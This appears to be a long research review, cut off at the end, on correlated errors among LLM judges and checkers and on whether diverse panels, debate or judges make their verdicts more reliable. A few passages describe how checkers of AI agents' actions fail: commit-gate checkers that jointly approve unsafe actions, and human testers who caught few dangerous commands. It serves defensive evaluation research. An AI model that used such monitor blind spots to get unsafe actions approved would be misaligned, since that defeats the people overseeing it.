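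Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. The more similar models also tended to be more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%).

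Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Another, simpler explanation is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own information, so if it has the same false information as the worker, the worker's mistake looks correct. Kim and colleagues showed how this works by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The marks were too high for models less accurate than the judge, because some of their wrong answers matched the judge's. They were too low for more accurate models, which lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. In a mortgage panel, these marking errors would appear as false acceptances and false rejections.

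More capable models were also more similar to each other. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models had higher CAPA.

### Do the models of 2026 still err together?

A checker built in a different way might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They compared it with three fast, cheap language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four had the same 5,003 judgments to make about pieces of writing, such as essays and chatbot replies, using criteria on which people had already given verdicts.

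Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict in 242 of 252 judgments, or 96.0%. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often they gave the same verdict to other texts with the same criterion and human label. Stronger models from the same three companies, including GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated 94.8%. For a second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 79.8%.

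Confident errors are an extreme sample of Jev's errors. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 points on six of the seven datasets and by 9 points on the other. Many of the confident errors are also debatable. Several people had rated the texts for 72 of them, and in 62 of those cases the raters disagreed.

Combining the judges did not clearly help. A jury's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of its best member. This held whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or the whole list, when they reasoned for longer, and when stronger models from the same families replaced them. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system in which Jev decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and a language model decides the rest. Even with the threshold chosen in hindsight, this system was at most 2.7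 points more accurate than the best single judge, because Jev was rarely right where the language model was wrong. It did save money, as the language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for questions that all 67 models tested got wrong. The models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Some of these may be marking errors, because the best model scored only 83.6%, whereas DeepSeek reported 97.3% on the same benchmark for its R1 model in early 2025. Chen's other test shows how guessing can hide a shared failure. On each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, every model failed the same ten questions. A checker that only approves or blocks is even more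 likely to guess right, so a panel's members may seem to differ more in what they know than they do.

Smaller studies disagree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 science questions that both missed, about twice the expected rate. For GPT-4.1 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, the excess was not statistically significant, but they shared only 12 errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models' deviations on 62 tasks. Claude's deviations had almost no correlation with Gemini's (0.12), while those of the other models correlated at about 0.90. Claude and Gemini were the two most accurate models in that test, so this result runs against the trend of more capable models making more similar mistakes. Some pairs of strong models may therefore differ much more than the averages suggest,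 at least on some tasks.

### Errors in the answer key

If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 of them. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

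Mistakes in the answer key could also make better models look more alike. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, all models are marked wrong on those, and their other errors are independent. Two models that each score 60% have a phi of 0.05. Two that each score 95% have a phi of 0.59, because most of their recorded errors are really errors in the key. Both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues used published answer keys, so this may account for part of the trend they found.

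Wrong reference answers can't account for all of the shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unknown quantities. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models with public weights judge whether statements were true. One dataset contains simple statements, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, and has almost no labelling errors. The correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.28 on that dataset, slightly higher than the 0.24 on the dataset with the least reliable labels.

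### Hard cases

How hard a case is for people explains little of the correlation between models' errors. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. This preserved the effect of difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, but removed any other connection between the models' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

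Forecasting is an exception because some events are hard for anyone to predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some correlation is expected even among good forecasters, because they will all be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which suggests that surprising events are only part of the explanation, although those figures come from other research.

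Cases that are easy for people but hard for every language model would fit Eckhardt and Lee's model if we treat language models as its population of programmers. But their model doesn't explain what makes those cases hard for language models.

### Shared training

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) studied agreement between models on questions with no true answer and no real difficulty. Thirteen models from four families invented multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist, in fields from physics to law, and named a "correct" option for each. Other models then answered the questions. They picked the inventor's option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four options. When the inventor had first written a paragraph about its imaginary concept, the figure rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

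The correct option was often the longest, but always choosing the longest would not have produced such high scores. The researchers also did much worse than the models when they guessed the answers themselves. The models evidently learned similar patterns for what a plausible answer looks like. Some recent models could guess the answers after pretraining alone, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Similar pretraining is therefore a likely cause, and later training can't be the only one.

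Later training, or post-training, teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied how it affects the variety of a single model's answers. They added one metaphor per topic to the examples used to teach a model to follow instructions. Adding a metaphor that the model already favoured, such as time as a river, made it far more common. Adding an odd one, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect unless they repeated it several times. Post-training seems mainly to strengthen preferences that a model already has. This would fit the finding by Goel and colleagues that similarity grows faster with capability in models trained to follow instructions. However, Fortier and colleagues measured repetition in creative writing, not shared errors.

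Models may also learn from one another. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX, a large model from before ChatGPT, could not guess the answers to the imaginary questions, while much smaller recent models could. The recent models might be better, or their training data might include text that other chatbots wrote. Developers also deliberately train models on other models' outputs. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on data from the judge or a closely related model. Perplexity's Decider learned partly from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same series, was one of the judges that repeated Decider's errors. However, the judges repeated even more of Jev's errors, and Jev's maker has not disclosed its training data. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that their results can't separate shared training from other possible causes, such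 as unwritten rating conventions that the human raters followed.

Models from one company's family share much of their data and post-training, so if those choices were the main cause of correlated errors, the correlation should be much higher within families than across companies. In two tests of 15 models, Chen found correlations of 0.53 and 0.40 within families, and 0.46 and 0.38 across them. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop in one of their tests, from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Most of the correlation therefore seems to come from things the companies have in common.

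Shared pretraining text is the best-supported explanation, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would require training models that differ only in their data, or only in their post-training, and comparing their mistakes. For now, it is easier to predict which models will err together than to explain why. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) made such predictions with modest success from how 38 models wrote answers to unrelated questions, without knowing anything about how the models were trained.

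## Which kinds of diversity make a panel more reliable?

A lender that wants its checkers to make different mistakes can vary the panel in six ways. It can use different base models, give one model different instructions, or raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. It can also give the checkers different tools, show them different evidence, or add people to the panel. Researchers have tested different base models and instructions much more than the other four. The results for base models conflict, largely because a model that differs from the best one is usually also less accurate.

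### When a weaker checker makes the panel worse

Suppose a lender's best checker is right on 90% of mortgage files, and the lender adds two others that are each right on 70%. Suppose also that all three err independently, although checkers on real panels do so less. The two added checkers change the majority's decision only when both disagree with the best one. They correct its mistakes on 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9% of files and wrongly overrule it on 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.1%. The majority is therefore right on 86.8% of files, fewer than the best checker alone.

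If each newcomer is right with probability q, the panel is more accurate than its best member when 0.1q² is greater than 0.9(1 − q)², which is true when q is above 75%.

| Accuracy of each of the two other checkers | Majority of three |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79.2% |
| 70% | 86.8% |
| 75% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 92.8% |
| 90% | 97.2% |

Correlation between the newcomers makes this worse. If they always agreed with each other, they would decide every file, and the panel would be right only 70% of the time.

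Giving the best checker a heavier vote avoids the loss but gains little. For independent voters, the ideal weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right, which is 2.20 for the best checker and 0.85 for each of the others. If there are two others, the best checker always decides the outcome because their combined weight is less than its own. If there are three, they can overrule it when they all agree, and accuracy rises to 91.0%, so the lender would gain one percentage point by running four checkers instead of one.

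Researchers found this trade-off in systems where several models propose answers and another writes a final answer from them. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that proposals from different models consistently gave better results than the same number from one model. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) varied the choice of models and the temperature. More diversity helped when the average quality of the proposing models stayed the same. But sampling the best model repeatedly often beat a mixture, because the mixture included worse models.

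### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

The most encouraging result comes from Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They tested panels of 2 to 16 agents, using three small models with public weights (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). The panels answered questions from seven benchmarks on mathematics, science, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks), medicine and popular misconceptions. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds.

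The study compared four levels of diversity. In some panels, the members had different personas, which are roles assigned in the prompt, such as "careful logician". The table gives the results for voting, and debate produced similar results.

| What differed between agents | Best accuracy at any panel size | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 16 |
| Personas | 66.0% | 8 |
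| Models | 71.5% | 4 |
| Models and personas | 76.9% | 2 |

Two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7%, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents.

However, the score for identical agents is an average over three panels, one for each model. A lender would use the best of the three models, so it needs to know whether the mixture beats a panel of that model alone. Yang and colleagues give the figures for formal logic. When the agents had personas and voted, the mixture beat the best single-model panel at three of the five panel sizes, by three to four points, and lost at the other two by one or two points. These differences amount to five questions or fewer, because the scores move in steps of 0.79 points, which implies a test of 126 questions. Without personas, the mixture equalled or beat the best single-model panel at every size, by up to 5.6 points. The three models were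 also about equally good at this task, as 16 identical agents scored between 42% and 44% whichever model they used.

Part of the benefit of personas may come from better instructions rather than variety, since the identical agents had no persona. In another test, on formal logic, 16 GPT-5-mini agents scored 6% with the default prompt and 49% with personas. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the default prompt probably led the model to answer in a form that the marking software couldn't read. Giving every agent the same persona might have fixed that too.

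### Counting channels

Yang and colleagues explain their results with an "effective channel count", the number of non-redundant sources of information in the agents' outputs. In their model, each channel has the same probability α of revealing any given piece of missing information. After K channels, the share of the uncertainty about the answer that remains is on average at most

(1 − α)ᴷ

If α is 0.5, three channels leave at most an eighth of the uncertainty. This bound applies to the information in the outputs, which a majority vote may fail to extract.

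To estimate K without an answer key, the researchers convert each agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculate the similarity of every pair of vectors, arrange the results in a matrix and divide it by the number of agents. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix add up to 1, and the estimate is

K* = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ

K* is 1 if all the outputs are equivalent, and it equals the number of agents if the outputs are all unrelated. For two agents whose outputs have a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and K* is 1.22.

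K* measures how differently agents write, whereas the effective number of votes depends on whether they err on the same cases. On the science questions, personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy by only 0.2 points. Using different models raised K* only to 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Telling a lender's checkers to reason in different styles could therefore raise K* without helping them catch more bad loans.

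### Twenty-three models and eight ways to choose

*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less favourable result with newer and more varied models. The 23 models, released between 2024 and 2026, ranged in size from 2 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-2B) to 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Each model answered every question five times on three difficult science benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience-Olympiad.

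The researchers chose panel members in eight ways:

- by size;
- by family;
- on the advice of GPT-5;
- by accuracy;
- by how much the questions they got right differed;
- by how much their wrong answers differed;
- by accuracy combined with either of these two differences (two methods).

They then used three methods to get a single answer from each panel. A router picked one model for each question before any model answered, a majority vote counted all the answers, or a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, selected the best answer.

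Most panels did worse than their best member, and adding models nearly always widened the gap. The comparison was strict because the best member also had five attempts in the voting and judging tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model's score rose from 29.4% to 32.2% with voting among its own five answers, and to 36.5% when the judge chose among them.

Panels from a single family did best relative to their best member, although most still scored below it. The two Gemma 4 models gave the best results, which their similar sizes (26 and 31 billion parameters) may explain better than their shared origin does. A few mixed panels also beat their best member. For example, when the judge chose among the most accurate models, the panel gained two points on FrontierScience-Olympiad and less than one on GPQA-Diamond.

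Choosing for diversity alone tended to select bad models, because a model that is often wrong looks unusual next to accurate ones. The trio whose correct answers differed most consisted of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the tiny Qwen3.5-2B and Chem-R-8B, a small chemistry model. Specialist labels were also a poor guide. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B did better than versions that other developers had trained further for physics and chemistry, even on questions in those subjects. Similarly, a lender's "fraud model" and "affordability model" don't necessarily have different expertise just because their names differ.

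### What an ideal selector could achieve

The same panels looked very promising when Marjanović and colleagues calculated how each would do with an oracle, an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever at least one member gives one. The oracle fails only when every member is wrong, so adding a member can never make it worse. But a real system has to recognise the correct answer without an answer key, and each new member also adds wrong answers to choose from.

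*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) shows how much of the potential gets lost. Agents carried out tasks on a computer, and a judge picked the best of four attempts, which came either from one model or from an even mixture of models.

| Models that made the four attempts | At least one attempt succeeded | The judge's choice succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 74.7% | 66.5% |
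| GPT-5 Mini | 68.2% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini | 75.6% | 66.0% |
| These three and Gemini 3 | 80.5% | 68.4% |

Adding GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 raised the oracle's score by 4.6 points and the judge's by 1.7. Using all four models gave the highest oracle score, but the judge made worse choices than with Claude alone.

Routers did no better in a test by Chen with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%. The most successful of four routers closed about 9% of that gap, which could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini, acting as a router with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. Apparently, the wording of a question is little help in predicting which model will get it right when the best one fails.

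The oracle score also counts lucky guesses. If five models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 76% of the time. The measure is almost meaningless for a decision to approve or block, because a checker that approves everything and another that blocks everything would together get a perfect score, even though a lender couldn't use them.

### Why the two studies disagree

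Yang and colleagues compared mixtures of models with the average of single models, while Marjanović and colleagues compared them with the best member, which is harder to beat. The small models in the first study were also about equally accurate on formal logic, whereas many panels in the second combined a very strong model with very weak ones.

Chen tested both situations with the same pool of models. Across all 455 possible trios of the 15 models, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions, and two points less accurate on easier ones. Chen then restricted the pool to six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Three different models from this group beat three samples of the best model by 2.7 points on average. On mathematics the advantage was two points, which could be due to chance. So diversity among models helps slightly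 when they are similarly accurate.

Differences in the tasks and in vote counting may explain some of the rest. Most of the questions in Yang's study have a short answer or a few options. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience-Olympiad require free-form answers, so software had to group equivalent answers before counting them. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a looser grouping rule turned some small losses into small gains. But mixed panels also did worse on GPQA-Diamond, where the options are fixed, so grouping can't be the whole explanation. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that earlier studies succeeded because they limited diversity, for example by using only three base models or by varying prompts and tools.

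The safest approach for a lender is to consider only models that perform nearly as well as the best one on the lender's own files, then test the panel on files that were not used to choose its members. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) shows why the test needs separate files. It reports a search for the best eight-member panel to judge which stories resemble each other. The selected panel scored 82% on the data used for the search but about 70% on new data, the same as a simple majority vote of the whole pool.

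### Different instructions and more randomness

Changing the instructions is easier than using another model, but it doesn't consistently make checkers' errors less similar. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested three personas (a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert) that judged whether evidence supported a claim. The advocate's and expert's errors correlated at 0.67 to 0.93 across all six datasets. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's on some datasets (0.29 on one) but nearly identical on another (0.98).

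Lower error correlation does not guarantee a better decision. In *Multiperspectivity*, making personas more distinctive lowered error correlation by 19% but also made each one less accurate, so panels with more and less distinctive personas performed about equally well (75.3% and 76.0%, in no stated order). *MARS* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini reviewers personas such as "conservative" and "aggressive" and found almost no benefit. Aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers, which led the system to change them. On a mortgage panel, such a reviewer would cause false rejections.

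*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) compared varying the prompt with varying the model, using panels that predicted which of two versions of a product would do better in a trial with real users. Replacing half of a 16-vote panel with votes from a different model, or from the same model with a different prompt, made no clear difference. For computer code, a study by Nogueira and colleagues, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), found that combining models improved reliability, and that the size of the gain depended far more on the choice of models than on the prompts. Kohli gave all nine judges the same reworded prompt, so that experiment doesn't show whether nine different prompts would have helped.

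Raising a model's temperature mostly produces repeats of the same judgment. In Chen's test of similarly accurate models, repeated samples of the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models. By the effective-votes formula, three samples of the best model are worth 1.15 independent votes, and three different models are worth 1.63. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) studied agents that label passages of text by theme. Temperature and persona affected how readily the agents agreed but hardly affected their accuracy.

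### Adding people

Errors are less correlated among people than among language models. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) measured this with the Q-statistic, which is 0 when two members' errors are independent and 1 when one member errs only on cases the other also gets wrong. Q averaged 0.86 among language models, 0.39 among people and 0.55 in mixed groups. These values aren't comparable with phi. For example, if two checkers are each 80% accurate and are both wrong on 10% of cases, phi is 0.375 but Q is 0.75.

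Voting raised people's accuracy from 55% to 61% and the models' from 61% to 65%, so people gained more but were still less accurate as a group. Adding a person who makes different mistakes from the models helps only if that person also catches problems. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, human testers stopped only 13.6% of the commands.

### Another brand or another source of evidence?

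The studies of voting mostly had models answer questions, whereas a checker looks for faults in finished work. If one reviewer spotting a fault is enough, weaker reviewers can't outvote a stronger one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%.

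Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer and not because it was a different brand. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI systems searching for mathematical proofs, has the same ambiguity. A Gemini checker approved three false solutions to an open problem, and a GPT checker rejected all three. The GPT checker alone would have done just as well, but it approved nothing in the whole experiment, so we can't tell whether it would have recognised a correct proof.

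In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the model and the evidence separately. Agents proposed actions on computer systems, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access, and two checkers had to approve each action. In many cases, the agent had relied on out-of-date data. The second checker read data from either the same source or an independent one.

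| Second checker | Unsafe actions that both checkers approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced false acceptance by about 40 points, and changing the model reduced it by about 11. In the mortgage example, changing the source would mean asking the same model to check the income with the employer, while changing the model would mean asking another model to read the applicant's payslips.

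The size of the effect depends on the experiment's design, because the researchers deliberately made the shared source unreliable. A second source would help less if the main danger were faulty reasoning about correct data. The checkers were also very small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini wrongly rejected 63% of safe actions when it read the independent source, so the pair with the lowest false acceptance rate blocked at least 63% of them. In a similar test with questions about company finances, a separate source showed no advantage. The size of the advantage for the strongest models of 2026 is not yet known.

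Different tools can bring in different evidence. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran 15 agents on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with different combinations of plain reasoning, running code and searching the web. The agents shared their answers over several rounds. They scored 32.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 29.3% when the best agent was run repeatedly at about the same cost. Groups with both code and search did better than groups with only one, although the agents' average quality was similar. The gains levelled off at about 12 kinds of agent. This supports varying the tools, but the agents were solving problems rather than checking decisions, and the result needs repeating on newer models.

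Checkers can also differ in method. Gradient Institute recommends combining AI judges with human review and rule-based checks. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that verifies an argument step by step with two AI judges that assess it as a whole. At least one of these three checkers erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two. So few errors are only weak evidence that the method matters. For conditions that software can test exactly, an ordinary program may be the best second checker. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a database that verified every condition at the moment of the change allowed no unsafe actions in 216 trials.

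Giving checkers different evidence does not mean dividing the file between them. If one checker sees only the payslips and another only the bank statements, both may find their documents in order even if the salary on the payslips never reached the bank account. Only a checker that sees both sets of documents could notice the discrepancy.

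## Should checkers vote separately, debate or answer to a judge?

Suppose a worker proposes to approve a mortgage after counting the applicant's overtime pay twice. Only one of three checkers notices the mistake. Whether the system approves the loan depends on how it combines the checkers' views.

If the checkers vote separately, the two approvals release the loan. Voting cancels errors that checkers make independently, but here two checkers made the same error, and the third checker's reason for objecting doesn't affect the count.

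A debate also starts with separate answers. Each checker then receives the others' verdicts, usually with their reasoning, and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, software normally takes a majority vote. The third checker may point out the overtime and change the others' verdicts, or they may convince it that it misread the payslip.

A judge is another model that reads the checkers' verdicts and reasoning and picks one verdict. It can choose a correct minority verdict that voting would reject, but it can also overrule a correct majority. It improves on voting only if it does the first more often than the second.

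### Is debate better than voting?

Du and colleagues (2024) introduced a well-known form of debate between language models and reported that it improved reasoning and factual accuracy. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which debate did not consistently beat a single agent, including one by Smit and colleagues (2024).

A debate involves several agents and communication between them. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two by taking a majority vote before any debate began. They ran five copies of one model on seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

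| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, everyone sees everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, everyone sees everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate, each agent sees only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Much of the difference comes from the simple arithmetic benchmark, where voting with Qwen scored 99% and the two-round debate in which all agents saw each other's answers scored 76%. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, voting and debate are about equal for Qwen (73.2% and 73.4%), but voting still leads by more than two points for Llama. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B, no form of debate beat voting. On school mathematics, voting scored 94.3%, the best debate 94.0%, and debate through a central agent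 at most 83.3%.

The paper also offers a mathematical explanation. Imagine an agent's belief as an urn of A balls, of which a share p have the colour of the correct answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right with probability p. It then sees m answers from identical agents and adds a ball of the matching colour for each. On average, mp of the new balls have the correct colour, so the expected share becomes

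(pA + mp) / (A + m) = p

In this model, the share of agents with the right answer is a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its present value. Debate moves individual agents towards or away from the right answer but does not change their average accuracy. The model treats every answer as one ball, however good the argument for it. If correct arguments are more persuasive than wrong ones, the share should rise, so the result assumes away the main benefit debate might have.

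Hao and colleagues found that peers' arguments helped individual agents answer more accurately. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,048 of them. The agents then answered the disputed questions again after either reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, or seeing the others' answers and reasoning. Individual accuracy on these questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone, and to 45.9% when they saw the others' answers and reasoning.

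Debate improved the group's decisions no more than having each agent reconsider alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the first vote was right 76.22% of the time, and both methods raised this to 77.35%. Compared with reconsideration, debate corrected 107 majority decisions and spoiled another 107, while using 57% more tokens. An agent that joins a majority that is already correct becomes more accurate itself but does not change the group's decision. Of the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer to learn from.

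Other improvements to plain voting also look modest. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighting votes by the agents' confidence, corrected for overconfidence, did only slightly better than counting all votes equally.

### The Ringelmann effect

In 1913 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements showing that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a similar loss in teams of up to 30 agents. They start from the effective-votes formula but let the correlation depend on the team's size N, as c / Nᵝ. The effective size of the team, as a share of its actual size, is then

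R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1) / Nᵝ)

The exponent β determines what happens as the team grows:

- If β is 0, the correlation is the same at every size, and the effective size can never exceed 1 / c. The paper calls this a hard ceiling.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size of a large team grows roughly as Nᵝ / c. With β at 0.25, doubling it takes 16 times as many agents.
- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

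The main measure is the diversity of the team's answers. Diversity is 2ᴴ, where H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all answers and p is the share of agents that give each answer. Thirty agents have a diversity of 1 if they all agree, 1.16 if they split 29 to 1, and 2 if they split 15 to 15.

The agents answered alone and then revised twice. In the debate condition, they saw their peers' real answers and reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw its own previous answer instead of its peers'. In the third condition, the "peer responses" were answers to unrelated questions. The table shows the results for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), mathematics problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

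| Test | Agents saw | Answer diversity | Questions on which all 30 agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Real peers | 1.12 | 30% |
| MMLU-Hard | Own answer | 1.21 | 24% |
| MMLU-Hard | Irrelevant text | 1.37 | 14% |
| GSM-Hard | Real peers | 1.79 | 26% |
| GSM-Hard | Own answer | 6.10 | 3% |
| GSM-Hard | Irrelevant text | 6.44 | 2% |
| GPQA | Real peers | 1.15 | 48% |
| GPQA | Own answer | 1.29 | 35% |
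| GPQA | Irrelevant text | 1.76 | 11% |

On MMLU-Hard, thirty debating agents produced hardly more diversity than one, because the copies already agreed almost completely before they communicated. On GSM-Hard, their initial answers varied much more, and debate removed most of that variety.

Despite these differences, debate and self-correction were about equally accurate. On GSM-Hard, accuracy rose from about 10% before revision to 26.4% with debate and 28.2% with self-correction. On the other two tests, the conditions were within a percentage point of each other. The extra variety on GSM-Hard consisted largely of different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured correlation between errors instead of diversity of answers, they found that self-correction also could not exceed about 1.4 effective agents, compared with 1.1 for debate. Correlation between errors is the more relevant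 measure for a panel that can only approve or block.

Irrelevant text and self-correction gave similar diversity on GSM-Hard, and nearly identical diversity with the larger Qwen2.5-32B (3.82 and 3.81). The paper concludes that the gains usually credited to debate come from answering again. The GPT-4o result fits that conclusion, but on the multiple-choice tests, irrelevant text left the agents more divided than self-correction did.

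### Mixed teams and small pilots

Teams of different models had a higher ceiling, but it was still a hard one, since β stayed at 0. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that such teams "escape" the hard ceiling. For debating teams of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, the fitted ceiling was 1.86 on MMLU-Hard (1.18 for Qwen alone), 2.85 on GSM-Hard (1.74 for Qwen alone) and 1.80 on GPQA (1.24 for Qwen alone).

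Qwen was also the easiest of the three to beat, because its copies were the most alike. The observed diversity of mixed teams of 30 was 1.34, 2.25 and 1.27 on the three tests. Teams of only Ministral-8B were more diverse, at 1.39, 2.45 and 1.56, although they answered larger sets of questions on the first two tests. The experiment therefore supports avoiding a very uniform model more clearly than it supports mixing models.

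Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested whether small pilots predict how large teams behave. They fitted c and β to teams of two, three and five agents, then predicted the effective size of teams of seven to 30. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen, 5.8% for Ministral and 11.9% for Llama. The simple effective-votes formula, which assumes a constant correlation, gave errors of 8.3%, 6.6% and 14.1%, so the second parameter helps only a little. For mixed teams, the error rose to 27.4%. A lender could use a small pilot to find out that 30 copies of one checker are not worth buying, but it would learn less about a mixed panel and nothing directly about accuracy.

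Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Teams of the stronger models were less diverse. Five copies of Qwen3-8B that reasoned before answering had a diversity of 1.02 after debate, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached only 1.04 on GSM-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Gemini 3.1 Pro alone but not in a team, so the study doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 debate.

### Why agents give in

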